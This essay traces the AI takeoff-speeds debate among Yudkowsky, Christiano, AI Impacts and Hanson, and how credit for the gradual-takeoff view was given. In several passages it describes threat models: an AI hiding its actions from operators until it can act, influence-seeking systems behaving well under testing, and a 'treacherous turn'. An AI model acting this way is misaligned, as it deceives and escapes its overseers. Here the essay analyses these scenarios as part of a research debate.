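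Yudkowsky mostly attacked the second premise. He allowed that you can always find some precursor if you look hard enough, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, but none that flew 80% slower. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. He also cited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance.

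The Amazon example is weaker than it looks because a company's market value depends on beating its rivals. A shop that serves customers nearly as well as Amazon can end up worth almost nothing, even if it would have been useful had Amazon never existed. AlphaGo is better evidence, because its strength at Go doesn't depend on a market. But Christiano's argument is about goals that many people are pursuing, and far less money depended on Go than will depend on general-purpose AI. AI Impacts raised a similar doubt about AlphaZero, a later system that plays several games, saying it hadn't investigated whether anyone had cared enough about playing many games with one system to work on it.

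AI Impacts had its own reason to accept something like the second premise. It considered whether smooth technical progress could cross a threshold where the payoff suddenly rises, as when gradually improving boats can at last reach the next island. It replied with an example in which today's guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on making the faster gun. If they succeed, buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly jumps despite the jump in speed.

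AI Impacts called this argument theoretical and didn't know how well the evidence supported it. The argument also holds only if developers can see the threshold coming and want to reach it. Yudkowsky described a threshold that doesn't meet these conditions. He said an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to wait until it is certain it can hide everything, and then it can act. No customer is paying developers to approach that point, so rising costs won't make the change gradual.

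### How often technology jumps

Christiano thought the historical record favored his basic argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The jump in explosive power had a clear physical explanation, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material and fission releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive. Christiano said he would be pretty persuaded by the arguments for fast takeoff if they were anywhere near as strong as that explanation.

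AI Impacts tried to work from a base rate. It first asked how often any technology makes a large jump, then whether some feature of AGI made a jump more likely. The base rate looked low. The group had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. It considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important.

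The low base rate depends partly on what the group chose to count. It excluded a number's first rise from zero, because the first scooter ever made would otherwise count as an infinitely large jump. It also excluded contrived measures and ones that nobody was trying to improve. Its example of the latter was the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest.

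This rule could hide the kind of jump that believers in foom expect, where AGI starts out high on an entirely new measure. AI Impacts replied that any important new ability should also move a broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That's reasonable for most technology, but it assumes people already track the right broad measure. The group also hadn't finished its investigation, and it counted large jumps without saying how many trends it had examined, so the count doesn't show how rare such jumps are. This evidence puts some burden of proof on people who expect a jump, but it can't show that AGI won't be an exception.

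### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet only humans build power stations. If such a small change made so much difference in evolution, a small change might do the same in AI development. Adding some computing power and making a few adjustments could take a project from a system about as useful as a chimpanzee to one that outperforms every scientist.

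Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, and that a trait not being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so he expected usefulness to grow more steadily. He argued that an AI about as intelligent as a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would have spent years making it useful. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have been enough to overpower all rivals if introduced into the world of 2018.

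AI Impacts gave nearly the same reply. It added that, if this reply is right, selecting for human-like success could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were human-like but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubted that individual intelligence accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans may succeed because language lets them share discoveries across a group, and if so, a single brilliant machine would have less of an advantage.

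*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later critique, separates two claims on which Christiano's reply depends. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting all along for cultural ability, meaning the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. The second is that AI developers will keep improving whatever makes their systems more capable. One claim can hold without the other. Developers may work hard on usefulness without knowing which ability would add most to it, so a large gain could still come only once someone finds that ability.

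In rough outline, Yudkowsky agreed that evolution hadn't selected for usefulness, but he thought the human case revealed something about intelligence itself. Evolution had added a fairly small number of genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee, and the result could handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which its ancestors had faced. He concluded that some small change must open many fields at once, and that AI developers might also come across it suddenly. He accused Christiano of explaining away the one relevant example and then treating smooth progress as the default.

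Christiano explains how a small biological change could have large effects without intelligence being especially prone to jumps, so the example is weaker evidence for foom than it looks. But he doesn't show that progress will be smooth when people do select for usefulness. He called the comparison a weak analogy, which is a more modest claim than calling it worthless.

A forum reader then asked about the gap between people of ordinary intelligence and the great mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was roughly the same size as theirs. Christiano admitted that his reply was a bit weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technological ability than it did chimpanzees. For fun, he compared the gap with the spread of human running speeds, and concluded that crossing it would be about as hard as building a car that goes 50% faster. Based on past improvements of that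 size in the land speed record, that would take around eight years. Information technology improves about ten times as fast, so AI might cross the gap in about 0.8 years. He posted the figures even though he said that they seemed to undermine his point and that he no longer thought the analogy was very good.

### One missing insight

Some people expect a jump because they think AGI depends on a single discovery, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". They think finding it would turn a nearly useless system into an extremely powerful one. Christiano mostly asked why anyone should expect this. AI Impacts gave a fuller account under the name "one algorithm", noting that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and that some people think the mental moves needed for Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Another possibility is that researchers already have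 the algorithm in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and only need more hardware.

The group replied that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. So even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, each is still unlikely to cause one. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is probably accumulating enough hardware, which people would traditionally expect to be gradual. AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if very simple innovations do tend to cause jumps.

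A reader of Christiano's forum post made the best attempt to fill in the argument, suggesting that researchers may be solving some crucial problem with the wrong kind of algorithm. For example, a naive method of sorting a list of n items compares every item with every other, which takes roughly n² steps, while better methods need about n log₂ n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against twenty million, so the better method is about 50,000 times faster on the same computer. If AI research were one such discovery away from success, the hardware needed for a very powerful system might already be running.

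Christiano knew of no such discovery with a significant economic effect, and asked for a real case. He said that even one would make him more sympathetic to fast takeoff, and that if they were common he would probably change his view a lot. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field, and agreed that problems many people care about rarely see such jumps, because researchers already have nearly optimal methods for them. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are rare where people have already put in a lot of effort, but it doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows whether AI research is near its own optimal methods.

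Another version of the idea involves universality, the point at which a system can in principle go on learning anything. Christiano thought AI would cross any such threshold long before it became transformative. He suspected that researchers could already build a universal learner that would keep improving without limit, given enough time. He thought they didn't bother because it would be extremely slow and because universality didn't matter much for performance. He said this argument came from his own picture of AI and was too complicated to set out in full, and that his case didn't rest on it.

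### Self-improvement before AGI

Recursive self-improvement had been central to Yudkowsky's case since the 1990s. Christiano answered it with his basic argument, that before an AI that improves itself very quickly, there will be a worse one that improves itself more slowly. A reader on the forum gave the example of an AI that decides to design better versions of the specialized chips it runs on. The reader said that by the time a system can come up with that plan, people will already be using less general systems to improve those chips as much as they can.

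A simple model shows how this acceleration could begin early. Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, and that AI does a share f of them in no time at all while humans do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as before. When AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The feedback therefore starts long before any system can do the whole job. But the model is also some comfort to Yudkowsky, because most of the gain comes near the end. If AI needs three years to get from 90% to 99%, the world has time to notice. If the accelerated research itself shortens that step to three weeks, it doesn't.

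AI Impacts was more skeptical than Christiano that self-improvement would lead to an explosion at all. It observed that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It wanted a strong reason to expect an exception, or a quantitative model of the loop that predicted very fast growth. It knew of neither, though it thought candidates probably existed because people had discussed the subject so widely. Christiano, by contrast, could accept very rapid growth at the end, as long as the loop had already been changing the world for several years.

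Yudkowsky thought earlier experience was a poor guide because a program could read its own source code and experiment on copies of itself, which people can't do. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagined an AI that a laboratory uses quietly on a dozen internal projects. Its successor works on its own design and produces something substantially better, the laboratory gives that system ten times the computing power, and a later version learns to hide from its creators. Each step has a precursor, but people outside the laboratory see almost nothing. He offered the story only to show that technical precursors needn't have large effects, and warned readers not to treat it as his whole view. It is a counterexample to the idea that Christiano's conclusion follows automatically, but it doesn't show how likely such secrecy is when many laboratories are selling their systems as fast as they can build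 them.

Neither Christiano nor Grace treated the matter as settled. Grace wrote that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about "local takeoff" gave it at least a substantial probability. She also thought someone could take over the world without any sudden step, although this seemed less likely to her. Christiano suspected that his list omitted or misstated the real intuitions behind fast takeoff. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that, years later, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

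### Whom they credited

AI Impacts doesn't name Hanson anywhere in the text of its page, but it doesn't credit anyone else with the arguments either. In her introduction, Grace refers to "AI X-risk folks and others" who had built up arguments over the years. The only person she names is Christiano, who she says "had basically the same idea at the same time". By "idea" she apparently means the collection of arguments rather than gradual takeoff itself, since she offers his essay as a slightly different account of the reasons to expect a slow or fast takeoff.

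Grace's wording recalls the earlier debate. She asks readers whether their favorite argument for "AI Foom" is missing, and she uses "local takeoff", the term Yudkowsky had proposed to Hanson in 2008. Anyone who had followed that debate would have recognized both terms. Neither text names Hanson, but these two web pages are not everything that Grace, a contributor to Overcoming Bias, wrote in those years.

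Format is a weaker excuse for Christiano's failure to name Hanson. In the opening sentence of his essay, Christiano says that "futurists" have argued about fast and slow takeoff for years. In the opening he also links to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, the most detailed statement of one side, but names no one on the other. Nor does he name Hanson in the passages on growth, the basic argument and chimpanzees that Yudkowsky later quoted. An innocent explanation for the difference is that Christiano was answering arguments for fast takeoff and had reason to say where to find them, but may have thought of the replies as his own.

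Christiano said much more about Hanson on LessWrong. *AI Takeoff* dates his forum post to 25 February, the day after the essay, and lists 66 comments on it. In one comment, Christiano called Hanson "a central example of a slow takeoff proponent". In another, he described extrapolating historical trends as the prototype of the slow view. He said Hanson's in-person debate with Yudkowsky had made this clear, although the two had argued about concentration rather than speed. He also tended to agree with Hanson that AGI wouldn't be a discrete product, though with much less confidence.

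One reader, who had found Christiano's presentation more convincing than Hanson's side of the foom debate but couldn't see any obvious disagreement between them, then asked how their views differed. Christiano replied that Hanson made many more detailed claims, such as that things are messy and have lots of parts, which were irrelevant to this conclusion. He disagreed with many of them and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

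That exchange puts Christiano at the third level of the scale, since he cited Hanson for specific arguments, including some he rejected. He didn't say there that Hanson had been first or had influenced him. His answer also suggests that he may have left Hanson out of the essay because he thought his own argument didn't need Hanson's. Alexander saw more continuity between the two. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he described the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

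Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who was explaining the opposing view in the thread, also grouped Hanson with the gradualists. He wrote that the question "Grace/Hanson/Christiano" cared about was often how well humanity or competing projects could keep up with an AGI project. He added that MIRI's disagreement with Hanson was perhaps more about whether AGI would be a single software product invented at a particular time and place, while its disagreement with Christiano was more about whether nearly equivalent systems would come first. So within days of the essay, forum readers had Hanson's name, a comparison of his position with Christiano's, and Christiano's reasons for preferring his own. But someone who read only the essay's opening on The Sideways View, the personal blog where Christiano published it, would have learned none of this.

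## How much of the new view was Hanson's

When a forum reader asked Christiano how his views differed from Hanson's, Christiano mostly mentioned claims of Hanson's that he thought were irrelevant. A proper comparison also has to include what both men said later. Hanson explained his position at length in September 2019 to two interviewers from Grace's group, AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019), and restated it in 2023.

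### Six points of comparison

| Point | Hanson | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gains happen | Across many firms, industries and places | Across many developers, with rivals close behind the leader |
| Length of the transition | Roughly a decade | Years, not months or decades |
| Route to powerful AI | Brain emulations, or a great many specialized tools | Machine learning |
| When it comes | At least a century from 2019, perhaps several | His test for slow takeoff sets no date |
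| Intelligence explosion | Unlikely in one place, though world growth becomes very fast | Very likely, after a period of slower self-improvement |
| Safety work now | A small core of researchers is enough | Worth a serious effort |

Hanson and Christiano were closest on how long the transition would last. Hanson based his estimate of a decade on the lengths of earlier transitions. Christiano meant the time between AI that lets the economy grow by about 50% a year and AI that lets it double in a year.

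A rough calculation puts Hanson's forecast on Christiano's scale. World output now doubles about every 23 years, while Hanson's growth modes point to a doubling about every two weeks, which is some 600 times as fast. Suppose growth climbs from the old rate to the new one in ten years, multiplying by the same factor q each year. Then q is about 1.9, and the four years before output first doubles in a single year contain

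1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ + 1/q⁴ ≈ 1.03

doublings. Output therefore just manages to double over those four years, and Hanson's forecast narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If the climb took nine years, it would count as a fast one. Hanson was extrapolating from very few transitions, so nobody should make much of the narrow margin, but the two forecasts are clearly of the same kind. Both are also extreme by ordinary standards. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view.

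Hanson and Christiano disagreed about how reassuring it would be to have several years. In 2023 Hanson thought a decade was plenty of time for the usual testing of big computer systems to reveal alignment problems. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that he was "scared even if we have several years".

They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano wrote in his 2018 essay that an intelligence explosion seemed very likely to him. Hanson accepted in 2023 that foom was logically possible, but was disappointed that so many people gave it a high probability. He agreed that the rise of humans, farming and industry had each probably come from a single underlying innovation. But he argued that in those cases large parts of the existing world had grown together, and no tiny part had suddenly exterminated the rest.

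Farming and industry fit that description much better than the rise of humans does, as Hanson had acknowledged in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). His precedents therefore support a shared transition only if rivals can copy what the leading AI projects do.

### A century away

The disagreement over dates matters most in practice, because Hanson used his dates to argue against early safety work. In the interview he distrusted the estimates of 40 or 50 years that AI researchers usually give. He said people neglect messy details when they think about something abstract and distant. Respondents to one survey also gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs instead of when computers could do nearly everything.

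Hanson preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. If a researcher answers 10% of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or about 38 years if the pace doubles every ten years. He acknowledged that past experience stops being relevant if conditions change. AI that speeds up AI research, as Christiano expected, would be such a change.

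Hanson also used lumpiness to argue about timing. If human-level AI depends on one discovery that takes 200 years on average, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which he thought might justify starting now. If it depends on a hundred independent steps that take two years each on average, the expected total is still 200 years, but the typical error is only about 20 years, so a very early arrival is almost impossible.

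This reasoning is sound, but it also assumes that most of the steps are still ahead. If researchers have already taken 95 of the hundred steps, or if each step takes two weeks, AI will arrive soon, with little uncertainty about the date. Smooth progress makes the date easier to predict but doesn't make it later, so someone can agree with Hanson about lumpiness and still think the work is urgent.

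Hanson thought the time to build up a research field was just before anyone needed it. He compared AI safety work in 2019 with asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He wanted some people to keep studying AI risk, since otherwise nobody could tell when serious work should begin. He thought 100 people, or even ten, would probably be enough. He was more bothered that altruistic people who think about the future gave so much of their attention to this one scenario. He also feared that the public would learn to ignore such warnings before the danger was real.

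### Which arguments match

Hanson's position and the new view match most closely on whether AGI depends on one missing insight. In 1998 Hanson denied that the important ideas would fit on one page, and ten years later he was still defending Lenat's view that AI needs a great deal of knowledge. In 2018 Christiano and AI Impacts both asked why anyone should expect intelligence to be so simple. Hanson asked the same in 2019, but he also made a stronger claim of his own, that in schools, firms and nations most of the value comes from many specific tools and little from the most general ones.

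He suspected that people who disagreed were thinking of someone like von Neumann and imagining that such a person must have been better in five core ways rather than in 100,000 small ones. That may explain why some people find a simple theory attractive, but it isn't evidence against the theory. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on this point, because even a simple idea can have a slightly worse version.

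Hanson and AI Impacts also both appealed to the history of technology, but they measured it differently. Hanson asked what share of all progress came in big steps. He said that the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a small share of its citations. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If a field made a hundred years' worth of progress and fifteen years' worth came in one day, AI Impacts would record a large discontinuity, while Hanson could still point out that 85% of the progress was gradual.

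Hanson applied his measure to AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky had cited against Christiano. He agreed that it was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo off trend by date but on trend for the computing resources it used. This reply helps explain the jump, but a sudden increase in spending can still surprise people who forecast by date.

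On humans and chimpanzees, AI Impacts was closer to Hanson than Christiano was. The group suggested that humans may owe their success to shared discoveries. Hanson gave a similar account in 2019, saying that modest improvements in watching, copying and fine motor control, along with language, let humans accumulate culture. But he said that these improvements crossed a threshold, after which humans advanced rapidly. That partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that small changes can have enormous effects. Christiano's main reply, that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, seems to be new.

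AI Impacts was also closer to Hanson than Christiano was on self-improvement. It observed that feedback loops rarely grow until they dominate the world, which is a general form of Hanson's argument about UberTool and Engelbart. Christiano expected the self-improvement loop to dominate eventually, and argued only that weaker loops would come first.

Alexander's remark in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* about revisiting Hanson's old arguments fits the AI Impacts page better than it fits Christiano's essay, because Christiano's central argument differs from Hanson's. Hanson said that progress comes from many contributors, whereas Christiano said that slightly worse versions come before better ones. Either can be true without the other. A secretive laboratory could surprise everyone by combining many small insights, and one great insight could reach the world through a series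 of gradually improving products.

AI Impacts used reasoning like Christiano's to answer the worry that whoever builds one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. It replied that nearly all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

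Some people expect a jump because more hardware might improve AI enormously. AI Impacts replied that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI approached human ability. This argument about incentives, like the one about faster guns, seems to have no direct counterpart in Hanson's 2008 case.

AI Impacts was less sure about uneven skills. By the time a self-driving car is safe everywhere, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. People usually start using a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers did with computer navigation. But the group conceded that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human who is still steering can't react at a computer's speed.

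### What Christiano and Grace left out

Christiano and Grace didn't rely on brain emulations, Lenat, or Hanson's projection of the next growth mode. This made their case easier to accept, because a reader who expected machine learning to succeed and distrusted estimates of prehistoric economic output could still agree that weaker AI would come before stronger AI.

The safety researchers made little use of Hanson's work on leaks, trade and common standards, and their argument was weaker for it. Even if each system is only slightly better than the last, one laboratory might build the whole series in secret, as in Yudkowsky's story. Hanson's work would have helped Christiano explain why outsiders might keep up, and when they wouldn't.

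Hanson also trusted law and competition to keep powerful machines in check. Christiano left this out of his case for slow takeoff because he didn't share that trust, and he explained why in March 2019.

### Why gradual takeoff still worried Christiano

*What failure looks like* describes two kinds of catastrophe, neither of which requires one project to outgrow the rest of the world. In Part I, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but what they really want is often harder to measure. For example, police can reduce reported crimes without preventing any, and a company can raise profits by manipulating its customers.

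People notice such problems at first and improve their measures. As the world grows more complex, even this becomes too hard for them, and they hand it to machines that are also pursuing something measurable. People lose control gradually and may really be getting richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Part II describes a more violent failure. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because that gets it more influence, and it can behave well when tested. If many such systems end up running companies, police forces and armies, a war or a cyberattack could set off a series of failures that people can't recover from. Handling small failures well might even prevent the medium-sized ones that would have warned people to respond more strongly.

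Christiano admitted that he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and his post has few concrete details. The post is better evidence that a gradual takeoff could go badly than that it probably would. He expected a fast takeoff to raise much the same basic problems, but inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

In AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He put the loss from complete failure close to 100%, so if only complete failure mattered, his estimate would imply that its chance was somewhat over 10% or 20%. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson doubted that AI was much worse than other ways our descendants might abandon our values, since human values have changed enormously without AI.

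### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered with the principal-agent problem, which economists use to study hiring. An owner, called the principal, hires an agent whose aims differ from the owner's and whose knowledge and effort the owner can't fully see. The agent can then earn something extra, called an agency rent. The owner gets less than a perfectly loyal agent would deliver, a loss Hanson called agency failure.

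Hanson thought the losses from agency problems would grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If the owner lost 20% of that value, an agent who produced 100 would leave the owner with 80, and one who produced 1,000 would leave 800, so the owner would gain from hiring the more capable agent. For Christiano's fear to come true, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the output that the owner ended up worse off than before.

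Hanson said he knew of no support for this in the literature. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet they typically find limited losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage a kingdom, and wrote that it was far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers.

Christiano replied in the comments that these models make the owner perfectly rational too. An owner who understands the contract and can refuse it will never knowingly accept a deal that is worse than hiring nobody, so the comforting result is partly built into the models. Hanson answered that some models pair limited owners with perfectly rational agents and still don't produce huge extra rents, and he asked Christiano for a concrete model that did. That was a reasonable request, though economists have rarely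 studied agents more intelligent than their employers, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results.

Christiano also pointed out that if a neighboring king hires brilliant advisers, the young monarch has to rely on such advisers too and give them more and more influence. This could hurt both rulers. In an invented example, each ruler starts with 10 units of control. If only one hires the advisers, that ruler has 12 and the other has 2. If both hire them, each ruler has 6 and the advisers have 8. Whatever one ruler does, the other is better off hiring, so both hire and end up with 6 units instead of 10.

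That example shows only that such an outcome is possible. Competition among the advisers might leave them with much less than 8. But Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency problems worse, and Christiano's worst case is that many AI systems stop cooperating with people at about the same time. Most agency models also leave out the laws and norms that stop an agent from seizing the owner's property. Those laws and norms may not hold if AI systems run the police and the army.

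The agency literature is therefore good evidence against assuming that a smarter assistant must be a worse one. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which people can't judge the work, realistically refuse it or enforce the contract. The burden of proof that Hanson put on Christiano is fair for an ordinary hiring decision, but harder to justify for Part II.

Hanson and Christiano disagreed partly about values, so they could foresee the same future and still disagree about how bad it was. Hanson had earlier compared people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who mostly want laws that protect their savings. On that view, a small share of a very rich universe might be enough for a comfortable life. Christiano also cared about who would shape the future beyond Earth, and counted it as a serious loss if human values became one minor force among many.

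Hanson and Christiano didn't agree on what their argument had been about. Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano had denied describing an agency problem and had said he was worried about the redistribution of wealth, which left Hanson "kind of baffled". Christiano did write that his scenario differed little from one in which AIs come to control most capital, but he also argued about the costs of agency.

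### What credit the overlap calls for

Hanson and Christiano agreed that powerful AI would emerge through a broad acceleration rather than through one project pulling far ahead, but they disagreed about the route and probably about the date. That overlap is enough reason to name Hanson when describing the two sides of the takeoff debate. A writer who presented gradual takeoff as a new idea would have to acknowledge that Hanson and others had published it earlier, but Christiano didn't present it as new.

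Christiano's arguments overlap less with Hanson's than AI Impacts' do. A page that traced its sources should have cited Hanson on the many small insights behind AI, on shared innovation, and on how rarely a self-improving team gets far ahead of everyone else. For Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions, a pointer to Hanson's related work would have been enough, and calling Hanson its source would have been inaccurate. Similar arguments don't show where either author got the ideas, so they can't settle whether either owed Hanson an acknowledgment of influence.

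Hanson and Christiano drew opposite practical conclusions from gradual progress. Hanson took it as a reason to wait, while Christiano thought it left people a few years that they could easily waste. Christiano rejected Hanson's conclusion, so he owed him no credit for it. But anyone who cites Hanson for gradual takeoff should add that he thought most of the safety effort was premature, or readers will assume he supported it.

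Hanson complained in his reply to Christiano that the people newly worried about AI had shown "almost no interest in my critique". Later that year he told AI Impacts that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition. He also said that people worried about AI risk now preferred to answer high-status skeptics who had thought about it less. His complaint doesn't fit Christiano well, since Christiano had answered him point by point under that same post.

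## 2019–2020: how the view spread and whom its adopters named

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, left one of the clearest written records of a particular text persuading someone to adopt continuous takeoff. When LessWrong reviewed its 2018 posts, he nominated Grace's post introducing the AI Impacts page. He wrote that it had moved him quite strongly towards continuous takeoff, though "from a position of ignorance". The voting results came out in January 2020.

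Because Shah started without a settled view, his case isn't evidence that Grace's list converted people who believed in foom. It does show how a newcomer could become a gradualist without Hanson, since Shah credited the text that persuaded him, which named nobody on either side of the 2008 debate. The AI Impacts interview of 2019 shows, however, that Grace's group wasn't ignoring Hanson.

### Many services instead of one agent

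Early in 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, published a book-length report called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that powerful AI would probably take the form of many services, each doing a fairly narrow job such as translating, testing software or developing new services. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. By the time someone could easily build a self-modifying agent, the world would already have AI of comparable ability, so the agent would have little advantage.

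Peter McCluskey's review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), described the report as an attempt to replace the paradigm that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been promoting. Two weeks later, Hanson wrote in *How lumpy AI services?* (2019) that Drexler's argument against lumpiness was "somewhat similar" to his own, but was about tasks instead of innovation. Hanson had argued that no single discovery would put one project far ahead, while Drexler argued that no single system needed to do a very wide range of work.

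Hanson's argument is about how a project gets ahead, while Drexler's is mostly about what its products could do if they had the wrong goals. Either claim can hold without the other. AI might improve through thousands of small discoveries and still end up as a few huge systems that do nearly everything, or a single discovery might give one company a great lead in making narrow services.

Shah accepted only part of Drexler's picture. In a passage that *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes, he agreed that services would probably come before AGI, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single integrated agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one, because deep learning had beaten hand-structured approaches in computer vision and language. McCluskey was also only mildly persuaded. He imagined people dividing a search for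 cancer cures into smaller goals and checking each one for safety, and thought this might delay the cures by anything from hours to months compared with using one agent, a delay that could tempt people to skip the checks.

Hanson answered with the economics of the firm. A company has to decide whether to make something itself or buy it, and making it tends to be better when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. The same reasoning can apply to AI services. Suppose one large system needs 100 hours for a project, while specialized services need 70 hours plus the time they lose in 20 handovers. The services are faster if each handover takes one hour, for a total of 90 hours, but slower if each takes two, for a total of 110.

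Hanson thought people usually overestimate the advantages of size. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, but he said most scholars no longer expect this of unregulated firms. He also thought beginners underestimate how hard it is to build large programs without internal structure. These are useful precedents, but how much human managers can coordinate limits how large a firm can usefully become, and AI systems might coordinate far more. Hanson suggested that regulators who want many small suppliers remove incentives for large ones, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

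Hanson traced the services idea to work that Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller did in 1988 on software made of modules that trade with one another. The history of Drexler's ideas therefore predates both of Hanson's debates with Yudkowsky, and Hanson didn't claim that Drexler had borrowed from him. He complained about Drexler's critics, who he thought treated the history of software and business as largely irrelevant to AI.

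### The shift as a change in arguments

That May, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) tried to sort out why different people prioritized AI. He divided the argument in *Superintelligence* into three parts: the danger comes from failure to align AI, AI's abilities jump sharply, and the likely result is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss.

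A sudden jump in AI capability would rule out trial and error and let one system overpower everyone else. It would also make a "treacherous turn" more plausible, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns against people once strong. If progress is continuous, people would expect to see weaker systems try this and fail.

Adamczewski wrote that Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still argued that misaligned AI could cause human values to lose control of the future. Other people had proposed dangers that didn't depend on alignment, such as deliberate misuse or a greater chance of war between major powers. Adamczewski wanted people to say which of these arguments motivated them. Someone who works on AI safety only because of foom has a reason to reconsider if foom looks unlikely, while someone worried about war may not.

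Adamczewski's abstract doesn't name Hanson, partly because Adamczewski was classifying reasons to prioritize AI, and Hanson thought most people should wait. But Hanson had published his doubts about a sudden jump in AI capabilities long before 2018, and the abstract mentions only Christiano and Grace in connection with dropping the assumption of a jump. Adamczewski could accurately have said that Christiano and Grace combined an older doubt about foom with a continuing concern about alignment. He did credit ideas he had received directly. He wrote the document in February 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and said that many of its ideas originally came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there.

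The philosopher Will MacAskill gave a similar account on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He contrasted Bostrom's arguments with Christiano's picture of somewhat misaligned AIs slowly gaining power, and said that many of the most prominent people were no longer pushing the older arguments. This worried some listeners, because people who keep a conclusion after replacing their reasons for it may be defending something they had already decided to believe.

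### An attempt to join the old and new arguments

Sammy Martin replied to MacAskill in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, arguing that less had changed than it seemed. He read the old argument as claiming that once an AI exceeded humans in every relevant ability, it could improve AI research, and progress would then be very fast. The argument didn't cover the years before such a system existed, so Christiano could accept all of it and still expect weaker systems to change the world first.

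Martin illustrated this by adding a red curve to a diagram from *Superintelligence*. On Bostrom's curve, AI improves at a fairly steady rate until it reaches the human level, and then the curve suddenly steepens. Martin's curve steepens gradually before that point, because weaker AI already helps with research. The two curves end up about equally steep. If the underlying research is equally difficult for both, the gradual curve also reaches the human level sooner, so someone who switches from expecting a sudden takeoff to expecting a continuous one may have to forecast human-level AI sooner.

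Martin's account reconciles Yudkowsky with Christiano fairly well. It works less well for gradualists who, like AI Impacts, doubted that self-improvement would lead to an explosion at all, and even less well for Hanson, who had spent years denying that a single self-improving system would outrun everyone else. Martin supported his account with Christiano's remark that people in alignment and safety roughly agreed about what human-level AI would do, but that agreement is easier to find if Hanson is excluded.

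Martin relied on Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions to explain why progress before that point should be continuous. He added that most technologies combine many small innovations and still partly work without some of them. His example of the normal case is guns, which were at first worse than crossbows in several ways and improved through a long series of inventions. Aircraft jumped ahead partly because few people were working on them. Many people are working on AI, so Martin thought it could resemble aircraft only if they saw little value in it. AI might still resemble nuclear weapons, the usual exception, if general intelligence needs several abilities at once.

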